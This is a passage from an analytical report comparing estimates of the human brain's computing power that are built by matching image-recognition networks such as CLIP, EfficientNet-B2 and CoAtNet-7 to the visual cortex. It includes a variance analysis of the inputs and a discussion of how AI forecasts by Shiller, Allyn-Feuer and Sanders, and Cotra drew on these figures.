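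His whole-brain figure is therefore an input to the comparison, not a result of it. The match with CLIP is some evidence that the figure is reasonable, but the test is loose. By his estimate, the human visual cortex performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, so a network "between" monkey and human could have used anything from 10^21 to 10^24.

Cannell's other numbers can be put into the running formula, though he did not do this himself. He estimated that CLIP uses about 10^11 FLOPs per image. He thought that classifying images involves roughly 10% of the neurons used for vision, and that vision takes about 10% of the computation in most brains. At ten images a second, CLIP needs 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 10% twice gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is a hundred times lower than his own 10^16, because the formula as used here treats CLIP as equal to a person (k = 1) and he did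 not.

Converting from training computation gives the same answer. Dividing 10^21 by 10% twice gives 10^23 operations, and spreading them over a billion seconds gives 10^14 per second. The two routes agree because CLIP went through its 400 million pictures 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion viewings. A person seeing ten pictures a second would take about forty years to see that many, close to the thirty that Cannell allowed. With CoAtNet-7 the two routes differ by a factor of 13, so the agreement reflects CLIP's training schedule more than it reflects the brain. In general, training figures combine the computation needed to recognise a picture with the number of pictures the learner needs.

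### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate with the inputs its author used, before any of the corrections above.

| Estimate | F (FLOPs per image) | r | k | s | a | W (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, image example | 10^9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^9 | 10 | 10 | 1–10% | 10% | 10^13–10^14 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^9 | 10 | 100 | 1–10% | 1% | 10^15–10^16 |
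| Carlsmith, high | 10^9 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3–3% (V1) | 1% | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |
| *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* | 2.6 × 10^12 | 10 | 1 | 0.3% (V1) | 100% | 8 × 10^15 |
| Cannell, converted from his figures | 10^11 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10^14 |

Every row assumes ten images a second, so the image rate explains none of the differences. If the true rate is five, every figure halves. Moravec used the same rate in 1976, when he multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by a thousand layers of simple processing and by ten images a second. He concluded that human vision performs 10^10 simple operations a second, each applied to one pixel. Drexler's and Carlsmith's networks also come to 10^10 FLOP/s, but this is a coincidence, since one of Moravec's operations would take more than one FLOP.

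Drexler's figure of 10^13 equals the bottom of Carlsmith's low scenario even though their inputs differ. Carlsmith multiplied the network's computation by ten and also credited it with ten times as much of the visual cortex, so the two changes cancel. Drexler's figure and the bottom of Carlsmith's middle scenario, 10^15, differ only in k.

W rises a hundredfold from Carlsmith's low scenario to his middle one, with k and a each contributing a factor of ten. It rises another thirtyfold from middle to high, because k increases tenfold and the high scenario uses V1, which is about a third of the size he gave the whole visual cortex.

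The CoAtNet-7 figure of 8 × 10^15 falls inside the middle scenario's range, and it is only 20% below the scenario's top value of 10^16. Yet the inputs behind those two numbers are very different:

- The network needs 2,600 times as many FLOPs per image, which raises W by 2,600.
- The multiplier is 1 instead of 100, which lowers W by 100.
- V1 is 0.3% of the brain, while the top of the middle scenario uses 1% for the visual cortex. This raises W by 3.
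- The matched fraction is 100% instead of 1%, which lowers W by 100.

Together, these changes multiply W by 0.8. The first two are partly bookkeeping, because a network already thousands of times larger than EfficientNet-B2 needs less scaling up, or none. The last is a real disagreement. Comparing CoAtNet-7 with the high scenario isolates it, because both use V1 and similar amounts of computation (2.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per image against 10^12 after scaling up). If V1 is assumed to be the same size in both, the high scenario's result is still forty times larger, almost entirely because Carlsmith thought V1 spends 1% of its capacity on this task and the LessWrong author assumed all of it.

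### How much each input contributes

The published estimates cover only a handful of chosen input combinations. This report's own calculation varies the inputs over whole ranges to show how W is distributed. It holds F × r at 10^10 FLOP/s and lets k run from 10 to 1,000, s from 1% to 10%, and a from 0.1% to 10%. These three inputs vary independently and evenly on a log scale, so k is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

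On a log scale the formula becomes a sum, with every logarithm to base 10:

**log W = 10 + log k − log s − log a**

1. The midpoints are 2 for log k (a multiplier of 100), −1.5 for log s (about 3%) and −2 for log a (1%).
2. Each input is spread evenly around its midpoint, so the median of log W is 10 + 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 15.5. The median of W is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.
3. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is the square of its width divided by 12. On the log scale, k and a are each two units wide and s is one unit wide, so their variances are 4/12, 4/12 and 1/12.
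4. The total is 9/12. The multiplier and the matched fraction each supply 4/9 of it, or 44%, and the visual cortex share supplies 1/9, or 11%.
5. Adding the three distributions shows that 5% of combinations lie more than 1.44 units above the median and 5% lie more than 1.44 below it. The middle 90% of values for W therefore runs from about 10^14 to 9 × 10^16.

About 42% of the combinations of inputs give a figure between 10^15 and 10^16. A quarter give a figure between 10^14 and 10^15, and another quarter between 10^16 and 10^17. Only 4% fall below 10^14, and 4% exceed 10^17.

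The middle 90% currently spans a factor of about 750. Knowing the visual cortex share exactly would reduce that to 540, while knowing either the multiplier or the matched fraction exactly would reduce it to 130. Counting neurons in the visual areas more carefully would therefore narrow the range much less than learning what those neurons use their capacity for.

These percentages depend on how wide a range each input gets. If F × r also varied tenfold, it and s would each account for 10% of the variance, and k and a for 40% each. The evidence also supports different ranges from the round ones above. Networks with 10 to 200 times B2's computation come close to people on most recognition tests, and a visual cortex that fills a quarter of the cortex has 5% of the brain's neurons but 24% of its synapses.

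With those ranges for k and s and the same range for a, the median of W falls to about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the middle 90% runs from 3 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^15. About 70% of combinations give a value below 10^15, compared with 29% before. The matched fraction, a, now accounts for about 65% of the variance. It is also the input with the weakest evidence, so the reliability of the narrower range for W depends on the assumption that a lies between 0.1% and 10%.

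### When the inputs move together

The inputs k and a both depend on what counts as the task, although the calculation treats them as unrelated. Suppose recognition is defined to include locating objects and judging how to grasp them. A network would need more computation to match a person, so k would rise, increasing W. The visual cortex would also use more of its capacity for the task, so a would rise, reducing W.

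If the multiplier k and the matched fraction a rose exactly in step, from k = 10 and a = 0.1% to k = 1,000 and a = 10%, k ÷ a would always be 10^4. W would then depend only on s and would lie between 10^15 and 10^16. With a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, the middle 90% of W values runs from roughly 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16. The median stays at 3 × 10^15 in every case because correlating the inputs doesn't change their midpoints.

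Carlsmith's scenarios instead pair larger multipliers with smaller matched fractions. If that pairing held throughout, the middle 90% would widen to between 4 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^17. Someone might pair them this way if they thought image networks were crude and corrected for it twice, once by scaling the network up and again by matching it to less of the cortex. The link is easier to justify for a fixed task, because brain tissue might be so efficient that a small part of it does work that a network needs enormous computation to match.

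Changing only the border of the region also shifts the visual cortex share and the matched fraction in opposite directions, so their effects offset each other. If the two always moved in opposite directions across their ranges, the middle 90% of estimates would narrow to about 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16.

### Working backwards from a whole-brain figure

The formula also shows what someone must assume to defend a given figure. With F × r at 10^10, a brain of 10^17 FLOP/s requires k ÷ (s × a) to be 10^7. If the visual cortex is 3% of the brain and spends 1% of its capacity on the task, s × a is 0.0003 and k must be 3,000. For 10^15 FLOP/s, k only has to be 30. The table repeats this calculation for other figures and for three values of the matched fraction, with s at 3% throughout.

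| Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) | k needed if a = 0.1% | k needed if a = 1% | k needed if a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 10^14 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 10^15 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| 10^16 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10^17 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 10^20 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

If a is 1%, a whole-brain figure of 10^17 requires a multiplier of 3,000, which means a network that needs more computation per image than CoAtNet-7. That is well above the range of 10 to 200 that best fits the tests comparing people with networks, so anyone who accepts both figures should expect people to have some ability that those tests miss, such as resistance to adversarial attacks. If a is 0.1%, a multiplier of 300 is enough, and 10^17 is much easier to defend.

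A multiplier below 1 means that EfficientNet-B2 already does more than people can. Its errors on unfamiliar pictures make that implausible, so a whole-brain figure of 10^13 needs a larger matched fraction or a larger visual cortex. Measuring the visual cortex by its share of the synapses, 24%, would make every multiplier in the table eight times larger. At a = 1%, a whole-brain figure of 10^15 would then need a multiplier of 240, and 10^17 would need 24,000.

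### What later work took from the figures

Most writers who cite Carlsmith use his overall estimate, so the visual-cortex scenarios reach them only as a weak check on it.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities projects the number of digital minds in two ways, one based on what people will want them for and the other on how many chips will exist and how many minds those chips could run. The second depends on the 10^15 FLOP/s that he takes from Carlsmith, because if a mind needs ten times as much computation, the same chips can run only a tenth as many. He forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. He expects demand to limit the numbers more than chips do, so a tenfold error in the brain figure might change his forecast fairly little.

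The figure matters more in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They start Carlsmith's range at 10^15 FLOP/s, which leaves out his low visual-cortex scenario. They estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 300 times the top of his high scenario. With s at 3% and a at 1%, an estimate based on image recognition would need a multiplier of 3 million to reach 10^20 FLOP/s.

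Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this estimate to argue that hardware is about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain and will improve by no more than a factor of 100 within 15 years. They think it 80% likely that human-level AI will need within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation, which puts Carlsmith's 10^15 outside their main range. They then give a 16% chance that running such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming the earlier steps in their argument have happened. If the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, this would eliminate the efficiency gap. However, they multiply ten probabilities to reach 0.4%, so making the cost step certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise the total to only about 2.5%.

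Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast relies on a comparison of vision networks with bees rather than with the human visual cortex. According to Eleni Shor, Cotra argued that a transformative AI would need roughly as much computing power as a brain, and supported this by claiming that vision networks are about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor set out to test that claim on few-shot classification, in which a learner sorts pictures after seeing only a few examples of each kind.

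Comparing a network with a whole bee's brain removes the need to estimate the size of the bee's visual areas. It still requires an estimate of the fraction of the brain that does the network's task, because bees also fly, navigate and forage. Cannell estimates that a honeybee has about a billion synapses operating at 100 hertz, or 10^11 operations a second. EfficientNet-B2 needs a tenth of that to process ten images a second. If the network matches a bee at visual recognition, the two are equally efficient only if the bee uses about a tenth of its brain for that task.
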